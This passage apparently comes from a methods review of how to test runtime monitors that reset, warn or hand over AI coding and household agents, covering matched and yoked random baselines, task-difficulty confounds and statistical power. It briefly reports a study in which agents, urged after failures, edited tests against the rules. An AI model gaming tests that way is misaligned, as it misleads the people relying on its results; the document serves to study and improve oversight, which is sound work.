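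Matching the average rate lets the number of interventions vary by chance. If each of 200 runs has a 10% chance of a reset, the random group will usually get between 12 and 28 resets, not exactly 20. Shuffling the monitor's decisions among the runs removes this variation. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) uses a detector that reads a few of a model's neurons to determine when to nudge its internal state. One control shuffles the detector's decisions among the prompts, which keeps the number of nudges but changes which prompts receive them. Another keeps the detector's decisions but nudges the model in a random direction, which tests the intervention instead of the choice of prompts. Shuffling is easy when each prompt involves one decision, but it takes more care with long runs because nobody knows in advance which steps a run will reach.

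A random baseline can make exactly as many interventions as the monitor but make them at different points in a run, and the same intervention can have very different effects at different points. Sawarni and colleagues let a coding agent submit up to six solutions. After each of the first five failures, they randomly sent either a neutral note or a message urging the agent to edit the tests, which the rules forbade. The urging raised the rate of rule-breaking by an estimated 3.3 points (95% interval 0.6 to 6.1) after the first failure and by 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) after the fifth. These intervals overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In the rollbacks that Vasudev and colleagues tested, by contrast, nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps. A random policy that intervenes in those steps more often than the monitor will look worse for that reason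 alone.

Matching the number of interventions on each task removes any advantage the monitor gets from identifying hard tasks, so the comparison measures only how well it distinguishes bad attempts from good ones at the same task. This requires several attempts per task in both groups.

Matching on total tokens or turns is a useful second comparison for someone deciding what to pay for. Two groups with the same number of resets can have very different bills, since a reset at step 25 throws away five times as much work as one at step 5. But it is a poor test of detection because it lets the number of resets differ, so a monitor could beat the random baseline by resetting early and often rather than by choosing well when to reset.

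The wording of an alarm matters when the agent can read it. When Vasudev and colleagues kept their warning mechanism but removed the text, Qwen-3-8B's score rose from 49.7% to 52.0%, while GLM-4.7's fell from 71.0% to 68.7%. These changes are small, but as large as the critic's advantage over random rollbacks. If the monitored group receives a warning and the random group is silently reset, the groups differ both in how interventions are triggered and in whether the agent sees a warning.

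Agarwal and Jain's control was a sham message that arrived at the same kinds of moments as the real instruction and was about as long, but contained only generic advice to review the work. They ran GPT-5.6 Terra twice on each of 14 tasks that their rules covered. It passed 17 of 28 attempts with the real instructions, 10 with the sham and 11 with no messages. The gap between real and sham was 25 points (95% interval 7.1 to 46.4), though a separate significance test gave p = 0.061. The agent's behaviour changed more clearly, as it took the intended corrective step in 22 of 24 attempts with the real instruction and in 13 of 24 with the sham. The match was imperfect because some of the real rules blocked an action, while the sham only gave advice because Agarwal and Jain feared that repeated blocking without a specific reason would leave the agent stuck.

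This experiment reverses a random intervention baseline by keeping the timing and changing the content. It is good evidence that the text mattered, but the same instruction at a random moment might have worked too. Testing that would take four groups, one for each combination of real or random timing and specific or generic text. The monitor's message may describe an error it has found, but a random alarm has no error to describe. The experimenter can remove the description from both groups' messages or give the random group a message from another run of the same task.

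### The problem with tossing a coin at every step

The obvious random monitor has a fixed chance of firing at each step, so it is more likely to interrupt longer runs. At 5% per step, a 10-step run has a 40% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a 30-step run has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰).

Suppose an agent solves half its tasks, always in 10 steps, and fails the other half by running to a 30-step limit. Each run can be reset once, which starts a new attempt with a full budget and a 50% chance of success. If the baseline resets at random with a 5% chance at each step, then out of 100 runs it resets about 20 of the 50 that would have succeeded and 39 of the 50 that would have failed. About 30 of the new attempts succeed, so the success rate rises from 50% to nearly 60%. Choosing the same number of runs at random before they start, and resetting each one somewhere in its first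 10 steps, would leave the success rate at 50% on average.

The coin's advantage comes entirely from the later steps. During the first ten, it interrupts good and bad runs equally often. After that, only bad runs are left, so it interrupts only runs that will fail. Overall, the coin therefore interrupts bad runs more often than good ones, even though it is random at each step. A monitor that does detect some failures might not beat it.

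The error can also go the other way. If good runs take 30 steps and the agent gives up after 10 in bad ones, the same coin resets 39 good runs and 20 bad ones, which lowers the success rate by nearly 10 points. A useless monitor that reset 59% of each kind would then beat this baseline by the same amount.

One solution is to copy the monitor's firing rate at each step. Suppose the monitor resets 20 of the 200 runs that reach step 6, and 24 of the 80 runs that reach step 20 without an earlier reset. The random baseline then fires with probability 10% at step 6 and 30% at step 20, with the rates for other steps set the same way. If the cap allows a second reset, its timing needs a separate set of rates. Run length then helps both groups equally, and any remaining difference comes from which surviving runs the monitor picks.

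Another solution is to fix the number of interventions per run before the run starts, as in the lottery. A run's length then doesn't affect whether it gets a reset, as long as the reset comes early enough for nearly every run to reach it. However, the random resets may come much earlier than the monitor's and leave more of the budget for the new attempt.

These two solutions can lead to opposite conclusions. In the example where good runs take 10 steps, a monitor that resets every run still going at step 11 would rescue 25 runs and raise the success rate to 75%. Its selection gain would be 25 points against a lottery with the same number of resets, but zero against a baseline with the same reset rate at each step, because that baseline also resets every run that reaches step 11.

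Whether to credit the monitor with those 25 points depends on what it would replace. If a developer could find step 11 by looking at a few old runs, a timer would work just as well, and the monitor should get no credit. Sheng and colleagues made this comparison with their robot. Their monitor waited until a set time and then fired when the arm stalled, while a simple timer fired at the set time regardless. In both cases the arm then moved back to an earlier position. On the task where this helped, the monitor raised success by 14.9 points and the timer by 15.3, so they detected no benefit from watching for a stall. The movement did matter, because just pausing the arm changed success by less than two points.

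Unlike a timer, a monitor can adjust its timing to each task, waiting longer on tasks that normally take many steps. A baseline that matches the monitor's intervention rates across all tasks together gives the monitor credit for this adjustment, while one that matches them separately for each task does not. Matching per task is right for testing a claim that the monitor detects failure from what the agent is doing. If the claim is that the monitor intervenes at the right time, it is fairer to match only the number of interventions and add a timer as another baseline.

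### Matched and tuned random monitors

A matched random monitor fires at the same rate as the monitor under test, while a tuned one fires at whatever rate gives the best results. For a single decision, the best rate is always 0% or 100%, but with many decisions in a run it can be in between. In the example with 10-step successes and 30-step failures, firing randomly on 1% of steps raises the success rate by 4 points, and firing on 5% raises it by nearly 10. Firing on 20% raises it by less than 3, because it interrupts most of the runs that would have succeeded.

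Suppose a real monitor resets 18 of 100 runs and gains 7 points. The 1% coin also resets about 18 runs, which makes it the matched baseline, and the monitor beats it by 3 points. The tuned coin gains nearly 10 points but resets 59 runs. The monitor's resets are therefore better targeted than the same number of random ones, but a developer with plenty of computing would gain more from the tuned coin.

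Barbi and colleagues tuned the random monitor in their guessing game, which made it a stronger baseline. Tuning finds only the best uninformed policy of that form, and other forms can also help. In the example, the timer at step 11 gains 25 points without reading anything. The random monitor should be tuned on separate tasks, because picking the best of ten probabilities on the test tasks favours whichever one did well by chance. The real monitor's threshold should get the same amount of tuning.

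### Borrowing another run's alarms

Experimental psychologists have long used a control called yoking, which matches the number and timing of events without estimating firing rates. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) describes the best-known case, an experiment Seligman and Maier published in 1967. They put pairs of dogs in harnesses and gave them electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end a shock by pressing a panel with its head. Its yoked partner received the same number of shocks, of the same length, but pressing its panel did nothing. A day later, the dogs that had been able to end the shocks learned to escape new ones by jumping a barrier, and they learned as well as dogs that had not been shocked before. Most of the yoked dogs did not learn to escape.

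For agents, the experimenter runs the monitored system on a task and records the steps at which the monitor raises an alarm, say 7 and 19. The experimenter then runs the same agent on the same task again and schedules interventions at those steps. This matches the task, the number of interventions and their scheduled steps, and the messages can be matched too. Because the first run triggered the alarms, their timing is unrelated to the agent's behaviour in the second.

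Each run in a yoked pair needs its own random draws. Sheng and colleagues found that repeated trials always ended the same way when they fixed the random numbers behind their robot's movements. If a yoked agent run were identical to its partner up to the first alarm, that alarm would be equally appropriate in both runs, and the comparison would show no skill in even a perfect monitor.

Sometimes the partner finishes before its scheduled alarm. The simplest rule is to let its result stand, deliver no intervention, and report how many interventions each group received. But the groups may then receive very different numbers of interventions. Suppose again that good runs end at step 10 and bad ones at step 30, and a monitor resets every run still going at step 20. It makes 50 resets in 100 runs and raises success from 50% to 75%. If the experimenter assigns those 50 alarms to randomly chosen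 partners, half the partners will already have finished. The other 25 get a reset, and the yoked group reaches only 62.5%. The monitor's 12.5-point advantage comes from delivering twice as many resets, but it could be mistaken for skill.

A better method is to start several partner runs for each task and assign each alarm at random to one that is still running at that step. In the example, all 50 alarms then reach an active run and the two groups tie at 75%, the correct result for a monitor that uses only elapsed time. If no partner is still running, the experimenter should record a missed alarm. Moving the alarm to an earlier step would give the new attempt a larger budget, and resetting a finished run would destroy successes that no live monitor could have affected. Discarding the pair would remove short runs from the comparison, and these may succeed more often.

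### Church's objection

*Systematic effect of random error in the yoked control design* (Church, 1964) argues that yoking can create a difference between the groups even if no subject learns anything. *What does the headless cockroach remember?* (Willner, 1978) explains the problem using experiments in which a trained headless cockroach and its yoked partner were both shocked whenever the trained one's leg touched salt water. The shocks stop for both animals when the trained cockroach lifts its leg, but they continue if the yoked one lifts its leg while the trained one's is still down.

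A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a shock makes any cockroach lift its leg for either 5 or 15 seconds, with equal probability, and each new shock starts a new lift. The trained animal gets a shock the moment its leg drops, so its leg is up nearly all the time. Its partner gets a shock at the same moments, regardless of where its own leg is. If the partner's lift lasts 5 seconds and the trained animal's lasts 15, the partner's leg stays down for 10 seconds until the next shock. On average, the partner's leg is down a quarter of the time. An observer might conclude that the trained cockroach has learned to avoid shocks, although both animals have only a reflex.

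Cormier (1974), in *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, tested the objection on 228 rabbits. In earlier research, people who could prevent a puff of air by closing an eye had learned to blink more reliably than their yoked partners. Cormier tried several changes to the design, including matching the partners beforehand and using animals as their own partners, and concluded that bias caused the difference between the groups in rabbits. Willner accepted the objection and raised another, that the cockroaches' apparent memory for lifting a leg disappeared after accounting for the leg's position at the start of the second test. However, yoked cockroaches learned more slowly for up to an hour afterwards, and Willner thought this might be real memory. Psychologists were still arguing about the design when *Response bias in the yoked control procedure* (Wasserman, 1988) returned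 to the subject.

Schulz's solution is to use two copies of one language model, which start out identical. Schulz argues that the random draws that later make them diverge favour neither copy. Two dogs, by contrast, differ before the experiment starts, and the shocks always suit the dog in control better than its partner. Testing more pairs of dogs does not remove this bias.

In Schulz's first experiment, copies of the small model Qwen3-0.6B played a game with two choices per round. One copy in each pair usually earned a reward for a particular pair of answers, while the other, yoked copy received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both then trained on a new task, and the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers improved faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 points. But the copies had also practised different answers, since those with control gave the rewarded pair in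 4,039 of 4,096 rounds and the yoked copies in only 634. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on identical, prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. The copy whose rewards depended on the answers still learned faster in all 16 pairs.

Schulz also included copies that received no rewards. In a version of the first experiment with new starting models, the yoked copies learned about as fast as the copies without rewards, so the difference came from a benefit to the copies with control, not from harm to the yoked ones. An agent experiment needs a no-intervention baseline for the same reason. Without one, we can't tell whether a monitored group beat a yoked group because the monitor helped or because the badly timed resets did damage.

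Using copies removes lasting differences between individuals, but not chance variation within them. The two cockroaches in the made-up example were identical, and the trained one still did better. The same will happen with two runs of one agent because, if the monitor is any good, an alarm suits the run that triggered it better than it suits the partner run.

For a monitor, though, the experimenter wants to measure that effect. Church objected to treating a better fit between shocks and behaviour as proof of learning. A test of a monitor only needs to show that the alarms came at better moments for that run than for another run of the same task, not that the agent learned anything. The objection still applies if the partners differ in some other way, for example if one group uses a newer version of the model or the experimenter replays alarms from a hard task on an easy one.

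## Telling hard tasks from runs that have gone wrong

A monitor can look more useful than it is when tasks differ in difficulty. It can predict failure accurately just by recognising hard tasks, but on a hard task a fresh attempt may be no more likely to succeed than the run it replaces.

### An accurate monitor that gains nothing

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, and the agent solves them 90% of the time whether it continues or starts again (q = s = 0.9). The other half are hard, with q = s = 0.1. The monitor ignores the agent's behaviour and raises an alarm on every hard task. Out of 100 runs, 45 of the 50 on hard tasks would fail, as would 5 of the 50 on easy tasks. The monitor therefore catches 45 of the 50 failures (τ = 0.9) and interrupts 5 of the 50 successes (φ = 0.1).

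Across all tasks, q and s both average 0.5, so the single-task formula predicts a gain of 20 points. The true gain is zero, because the 50 hard runs would produce 5 successes if left alone, and the 50 restarts that replace them also produce 5. Random resets gain nothing either, so the selection gain is also zero.

Jain and Vedam warn that mixing tasks can break the formula's independence assumption, even if it holds for each task. Here, restarts would succeed half the time across all tasks but only 10% of the time after an alarm, because every alarm occurs on a hard task. Using s = 0.1 in the formula gives the correct answer, zero. Anyone applying the formula to pooled data should therefore measure how often restarts succeed after an alarm, not how often the agent succeeds overall.

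Using the same success rates, Shi and Assunção (2026) show in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that a score based only on whether a task is hard reaches an AUROC of 0.90 across all runs, but only 0.50 among runs of the same task. The score also misses the five failures on easy tasks, which are the most worth retrying because a restart works 90% of the time. A monitor that flagged only those five would miss nine failures in ten but would rescue 4.5 runs on average.

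Mixing tasks also exaggerates how much a perfect monitor could add. The limit q(1 − q) is 25 points for the pooled q of 0.5, but only 9 points on each task in the example. The other 16 points are the variance in q between tasks, which a monitor can't gain by restarting the same agent because a restart does not make a hard task easier.

### Gains between tasks and within them

The selection gain is the covariance between the alarm, A, and the benefit of intervening, D. A standard identity splits it into two parts:

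Cov(A, D) = E[Cov(A, D within a task)] + Cov(a task's firing rate, its average benefit)

The within-task part is positive if alarms tend to occur in the runs of a task that benefit most from intervention. For clean restarts, it is the average over tasks of q(1 − q)(τ − φ), using each task's own rates. The between-task part is positive if the monitor fires more often on tasks where intervening has a better average effect. Both are zero in the example, because the monitor treats all runs of a task alike and restarts have no average benefit on any task.

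The between-task part is often not zero, because a restart usually has less budget than the run it replaces. Suppose this lowers restart success to 0.6 on easy tasks and 0.05 on hard ones. A monitor that restarts all 50 hard runs then loses 2.5 successes, while restarting 50 runs at random loses 8.75, mostly on easy tasks. The monitor beats random restarts by 6.25 points without using any information about the run, but it does worse than leaving every run alone.

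Srinivasan, Li and colleagues found this pattern in real data in *Continue or Restart?* (2026). They simulated restarts on 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents, covering four combinations of model and agent software. Restarts came after 20,000 tokens, under a total limit of 75,000. Their monitor scored each run using features of the task and counts of the agent's actions, and restarted the runs that scored below the median. The baseline restarted the same share of runs at random.

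For SWE-agent with Qwen3.5, the monitor beat random restarts by 1.98 percentage points, and 1.75 of those points came from differences between tasks. But the monitored agent solved fewer tasks than the agent did when free to continue (20.7% versus 28.7%), and used slightly more tokens. In two of the four combinations of agent and model, random restarts did better than the monitor, again mostly because of which tasks the monitor chose. When Srinivasan and colleagues removed the token limit, the monitor and random restarts differed by at most 0.2 points in all four combinations.

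If a random baseline spreads its resets over all tasks, the monitor's advantage over it reflects both how well the monitor identifies hard tasks and how well it identifies runs that have gone wrong within a task. Matching the number of resets on each task, as replayed alarms do, leaves only the within-task part.

### How much of the AUROC is about the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested monitors on 80,036 runs by three Llama models and 67,074 by Qwen3-Coder, all on software issues, plus a smaller collection covering 17 models and ten domains. They calculated a within-task AUROC, which is how often a monitor rates a failed run as riskier than a successful run by the same model on the same task. The usual pooled AUROC pairs failures with successes from the whole collection, and over 99.93% of those pairs compare different tasks or models.

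The table gives their results for the Llama models.

| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's failure rate on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The predictor in the top row has the best pooled score, even though it uses nothing from the current run. The other predictors do gain some information from the run, but mostly late, when a reset would discard more work and leave less budget. Among runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the improvement is not explained by some runs ending before the later checkpoints.

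Failures by stronger models were harder to detect. For Qwen3-Coder, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20. Among the 17 models, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. A monitor that works on a weaker model may therefore fail on a stronger one.

Linear probes on hidden states helped little. They averaged 0.51 within tasks for each of two models, and for one model the data ruled out values of about 0.55 or more. Ruan and colleagues' probes could predict failure from the first round, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that such early signals may reflect task difficulty. However, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested coding agents, while Ruan and colleagues used a crafting game and an online shop.

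With these values, early resets can produce only a small within-task gain. At an AUROC of 0.55, the earlier formula for clean restarts gives an average selection gain of 1.25 points on a task the agent solves half the time and 0.45 points on one it solves 90% of the time.

When runs from several models are pooled, a monitor can also score well by recognising weak models. Shi and Assunção studied seven models that each attempted the same 500 issues once. The number of failures among 16 other models on an issue predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.92, while monitors that read the runs reached about 0.62. When two models attempted the same issue and only one succeeded, guessing that the generally weaker model had failed was right more often than the monitors were. Adding a monitor's score to a predictor that already used task difficulty and model identity improved prediction by an amount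 statistically equivalent to zero.

Runs can still go wrong by chance. In a separate set of repeated runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to the difficulty of the issue and 42% to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. Retries could fix many of these chance failures if a monitor could find them in time.

### Predicting the benefit instead of the failure

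Developers could train a monitor to predict whether intervening will help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. They replayed recorded runs by two small models up to a chosen point, then tried three actions from that same state: continuing, handing over to an idealised expert, and quitting. A utility score added points for success, subtracted points for handovers and steps, and gave zero for quitting. Regret is the utility of the best action minus the utility of the one the monitor chose, so lower is better.

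They kept the inputs and the type of model fixed and changed only what the model learned to predict.

| What the monitor predicts | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Utility of handing over minus utility of continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert will succeed | 0.124 |
| Utility of handing over | 0.094 |
| Both utilities, with a different decision rule | 0.069 |

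Predicting failure did badly because states with the same high risk needed different actions. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, where not even the expert could rescue the run at an acceptable cost. More accurate probabilities don't solve this. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated a confidence score until its average error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but its regret stayed the same because it still ranked the states in the same order.

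The benefit D is the difference between the utilities of continuing and handing over. It isn't the best target because quitting is also an option. A small difference can mean that both continuing and handing over would go well or that both would go badly, and quitting makes sense only if both would go badly.

Zhang and colleagues then ran 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 in place of the expert. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% of runs and succeeded on 45% of tasks. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. Handing over every run gave 40%, so frequent handovers alone don't explain the first controller's result. However, the experiment had no group with random handovers at a 35% rate, and it could not separate the effect of better handovers from that of better decisions to quit. Some of the gain may also come from learning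 which kinds of task GPT-5.4 can finish, which would be a between-task gain.

The improvement depends on an intervention that works. On two sets of reasoning questions, the intervention was to have the same model check its own answer. Replacing a failure trigger with the better controller reduced regret there by only 0.03 and 0.02, and the 0.02 reduction was indistinguishable from zero. Trying a second action from each state also roughly doubles the work of collecting training data, although in one test a quarter of the extra trials preserved 92% of the gain.

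### What a restart is worth at each step

The within-task evidence so far comes from monitors, so it can't show how much a better monitor might gain. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the value of restarting. In the study, Qwen3.6-27B attempted 150 issues from SWE-bench Verified eight times each. It solved 77 issues in all eight attempts and 28 in none, so a run-level monitor had little to find on those 105 issues.

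They studied 47 failed runs on issues with between two and six successes. They rebuilt the agent's working environment at many steps of each run and let the agent continue repeatedly from each of those steps, for a total of about 331 continuations per run. The share of continuations from a step that succeeded estimates q for that run at that step. They compared this estimate with s, the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed in the remaining steps.

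In 30 of the 47 runs, they found a step at which a fresh attempt was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They then ran eight real restarts for each of those runs, 240 in all. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time (95% interval 33 to 45), compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

That gap is probably somewhat too large. Shen and colleagues chose steps where their estimates favoured restarting, and some estimates will have done so by luck. In 13 of the 30 runs the chosen step was step 0, before the agent had done anything, when restarting and continuing are the same. But some later restarts did very well. On one Django issue, restarts after steps 2, 6 and 10 of three failed runs succeeded 18 times out of 24, while the estimated chance of success from continuing was between 31% and 38%.

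Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at the measured points would raise success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, if no restart interrupted a run that was going to succeed. A monitor could not find these points the same way, because finding them took hundreds of extra runs and the knowledge that the original run had failed. The result suggests that well-chosen restarts can help on tasks with mixed outcomes, but it does not show that a monitor could choose them.

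Restarting every run at step 10 would lower success from 44% to 37%, and restarting at step 30 would lower it to 27%. Runs lasted 61 steps on average and had a limit of 100, so a new attempt would often have too little time to finish. Restarting every run also discards runs that were going well.

### Why human judgement is not a substitute

People may disagree too much about where to intervene for their judgments to be used to score monitors, even though this would be less expensive than comparing outcomes. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three trained annotators used the same written instructions to label the same 56 actions of one coding run. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.047. One pair agreed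 fairly well, but another agreed less often than chance would predict.

Three annotators and one run are too few to estimate precisely how much people disagree in general. But the agent in that run went on to solve the issue, so a reset at any of the places they flagged would have put a success at risk, even if the annotators had agreed perfectly.

Better agreement between judges would not be enough, because they can agree and still be wrong about what matters. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each run. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer for 52 of 57 runs, yet each marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. The four judges marked 162 steps in failed runs, and the agent's measured chance of success did not drop at 107 of them. Restarting at the marked steps would have lowered overall success by 3 to 8 points, depending on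 the judge.

A human annotator was much better at leaving successful runs alone, flagging only one in ten. But of the ten annotator-marked steps that Shen and colleagues tested, five showed no drop either. Scoring a monitor by its agreement with such labels would reward it for finding steps that look like mistakes, whether or not a reset there would help.

### When it pays to recognise a hard task

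Recognising hard tasks can be useful if the system does something other than restart the same agent. In the example with easy and hard tasks, suppose an alarm restarts the task with a stronger model that solves 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. Handing over all 50 hard runs adds 25 successes on average, compared with 13.75 for a random 50 runs. The monitor's selection gain is therefore 11.25 successes, which is useful to a developer who can make only 50 handovers, even though all of it comes from distinguishing between tasks rather than between runs of the same task.

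The same is true of stopping early to save money. Stopping all 50 hard runs loses 5 successes, while stopping 50 runs at random loses 25. The pooled formula gives the correct selection gain of 20 points here because a stopped run never succeeds, so s is zero on every task.

For these uses, a baseline that picks tasks at random at the same rate is appropriate, and matching the number of interventions on each task would hide a real benefit. *LEASH* (2026) describes a system that hands computer tasks from a weaker agent to a stronger one when uncertainty is high. The system solved more tasks than random handovers did at every rate tested. *LEASH* also compared the system's handover timing with shuffled timing, using only the tasks the system handed over most often. The system's own timing gave higher success at a lower estimated cost, which is evidence that the system did more than recognise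 hard tasks.

A monitor that only recognises hard tasks should also be compared with methods that act before the run starts. A classifier that reads the task description could send hard tasks straight to the stronger model, or skip them, without spending tokens on the first part of a run that will fail. To show that watching the run adds anything, an experimenter should allow such a classifier the same number of handovers or stops as the monitor and count the tokens it saves.

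Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made a similar comparison by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. One policy chose the next task based on how many tokens each task was expected to use and another model's record on the same tasks. With two million tokens, this policy solved 162 of 500 tasks, compared with 53 when tasks were taken in order. In a test with a different model on 250 tasks, a monitor whose only action was to stop unpromising runs after five turns solved between 17 and 49 fewer tasks than the task-choosing policy, depending on the budget. Adding the monitor to the task-choosing policy brought no measurable improvement.

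They also simulated better monitors to see how good one must be before stopping runs helps. The within-task AUROC had to reach about 0.93 with a budget of five million tokens, or 0.84 with ten million, far above the 0.50 to 0.55 of the early monitors they tested. The task-choosing policy had an advantage that may not exist in practice, since it used average costs from recorded runs and another model's results on the same tasks, neither of which is available for a new task.

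When another model takes over a task, any improvement may also come from the extra attempt rather than the new model. Shi and Assunção suppose that one model solves 70% of tasks and another solves 60%, with independent attempts. Trying the second model whenever the first fails solves 88%, but trying the first model twice solves 91%. In their data on seven models, sending every failure to a second model raised success by 6.9 points, while choosing the most promising model for each issue in advance added only 0.4 (95% interval −1.8 to 2.9). A test of handovers should therefore include a group in which the same alarms trigger another attempt by the original agent.

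## How many runs the comparison needs

Selection gains are often small, especially if the monitor rarely fires. An experiment with a few hundred runs can easily miss a gain of 2 percentage points, or show one that isn't there.

### Where the noise comes from

Some of the noise comes from the agent's own sampling. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, and each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Lowering the temperature to zero left the variation about the same and reduced one agent's average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

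The choice of tasks adds more variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. The variance of a score is then the variance between questions in the chance of success plus the average variance from sampling answers to the same question. Only the sampling variance matters for conclusions about exactly these tasks, but conclusions about new tasks have to account for both.

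A random monitor's results also depend on which runs it resets, since it may happen to reset mostly bad ones. If the experimenter draws resets separately for each run, the spread of outcomes already includes this variation, and it needs no special treatment. But if the experimenter draws one schedule of resets and reuses it for every repeat of the benchmark, adding repeats does not average out the effect of that schedule.

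### The error of a difference

For a success rate p measured on n independent runs, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the monitored group and the random group each get 720 runs and succeed about 65% of the time, roughly the success rate in the guessing game that Barbi and colleagues used. Each rate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Because the groups are independent, the difference between the rates has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 1.96 standard errors, or almost 5 points, to each side.

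The number of runs needed depends on the power, which is the chance that the experiment detects a gain that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

where d is the true gain. For a 2-point gain at 65% success, this comes to about 8,900 independent runs per group. With 720 per group, the experiment would detect the gain about one time in eight. It would also exaggerate the gain whenever it did, because a difference has to be nearly 5 points to count as significant. The smallest gain that 720 runs per group can detect with 80% power is about 7 points.

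### What pairing on tasks saves

The two groups should attempt the same tasks. The experimenter then takes the difference in success on each task and averages the differences, so a hard task pulls down both groups and drops out of the comparison. Miller gives the number of tasks this requires:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/d²

Here K is the number of runs per task in each group, σ² is the average variance from sampling within a task, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the groups.

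Pairing saves the most runs when tasks differ a lot in difficulty. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between repeats. If each repeat had used 500 newly drawn tasks, the standard deviation would have been about 2.2 points. Comparing the squares of these figures suggests that about a quarter of the variance came from the agent's sampling and the rest from differences between tasks. By the same calculation, sampling accounted for about half of the variance for DeepSWE-preview, a weaker agent that solved 34.4%.

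The table shows the runs needed per group at 65% success, if the monitor's advantage is the same on every task (ω² = 0) and each group attempts each task once.

| True selection gain | Different tasks in each group | Same tasks, half the variance from sampling | Same tasks, a quarter from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8,900 | 4,500 | 2,200 |
| 5 points | 1,430 | 710 | 360 |
| 10 points | 360 | 180 | 90 |

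Pairing should work especially well with a matched random baseline, because mostly the same tasks will be hard for both groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work by Wang in which pairing made comparisons several times more powerful.

Few benchmarks have 2,200 tasks, so the experimenter will usually have to repeat some. Suppose there are 500 tasks, sampling accounts for a quarter of the variance, and the advantage is the same on every task. Five runs per task in each group are then enough to detect a 2-point gain. If the advantage varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, eight runs are needed. At 16 points, no number of runs is enough, because the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the benchmark is too large on its own. The experimenter would then need to add tasks or limit the claim to these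 500.

### Why repeated runs are not independent

Ten runs on each of 72 tasks provide much less information about an agent's success rate than one run on each of 720 tasks. If an agent has failed a task nine times, it will probably fail the tenth time too, so the tenth run adds little.

The usual measure of this is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that agent evaluations report it. With K runs per task, the variance of the average is 1 + (K − 1) × ICC times what it would be for independent runs. For ten runs per task and an ICC of 0.5, that factor is 5.5. The 720 runs then give about the same precision as 131 independent ones, and the standard error of the success rate is 4.2 percentage points instead of 1.8.

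On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can correct for repeated samples and simulate an experiment's power when the same items are hard for both models.

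A paired comparison cancels the difficulty that both groups share, but the monitor's advantage can still vary from task to task. The safe method is to average each task's runs within each group, subtract one average from the other, and base the standard error on how much these differences vary across tasks. Applying the formula for independent groups to all the runs can make the standard error too large or too small, depending on how much the advantage varies.

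Treating repeated runs of the same prompt as independent can make an estimate look much more precise than it is, as an experiment on a different kind of intervention shows. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of four Gemma 4 models that tended to get stuck repeating themselves when asked for long lists, such as every episode of a television series. They tested the edits on six new prompts with eight random seeds each, with the models' reasoning mode on and off. For the model E4B, loops fell from 18 of 96 outputs to 2, a drop of 16.7 percentage points. The 95% interval for the drop was 8.3 to 25.0 points when they treated the outputs as separate observations, but −2.1 to 49.0 when they resampled whole prompts first and then seeds within each prompt. The edit clearly worked on those prompts, but six prompts are too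 few to estimate reliably what it would do on others.

### Repeating the random baseline

A randomisation test avoids the formulas. The experimenter repeats the whole random baseline many times, with a new draw each time, and looks at where the monitor's result falls among the random ones. If the monitor's choices are no better than chance, its result is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The p-value is therefore

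p = (1 + number of random draws that do at least as well)/(1 + number of draws)

With five draws, a monitor that beats all of them has p = 1/6, or about 17%. Reaching 5% takes at least 19 draws, and with exactly 19 the monitor must beat every one.

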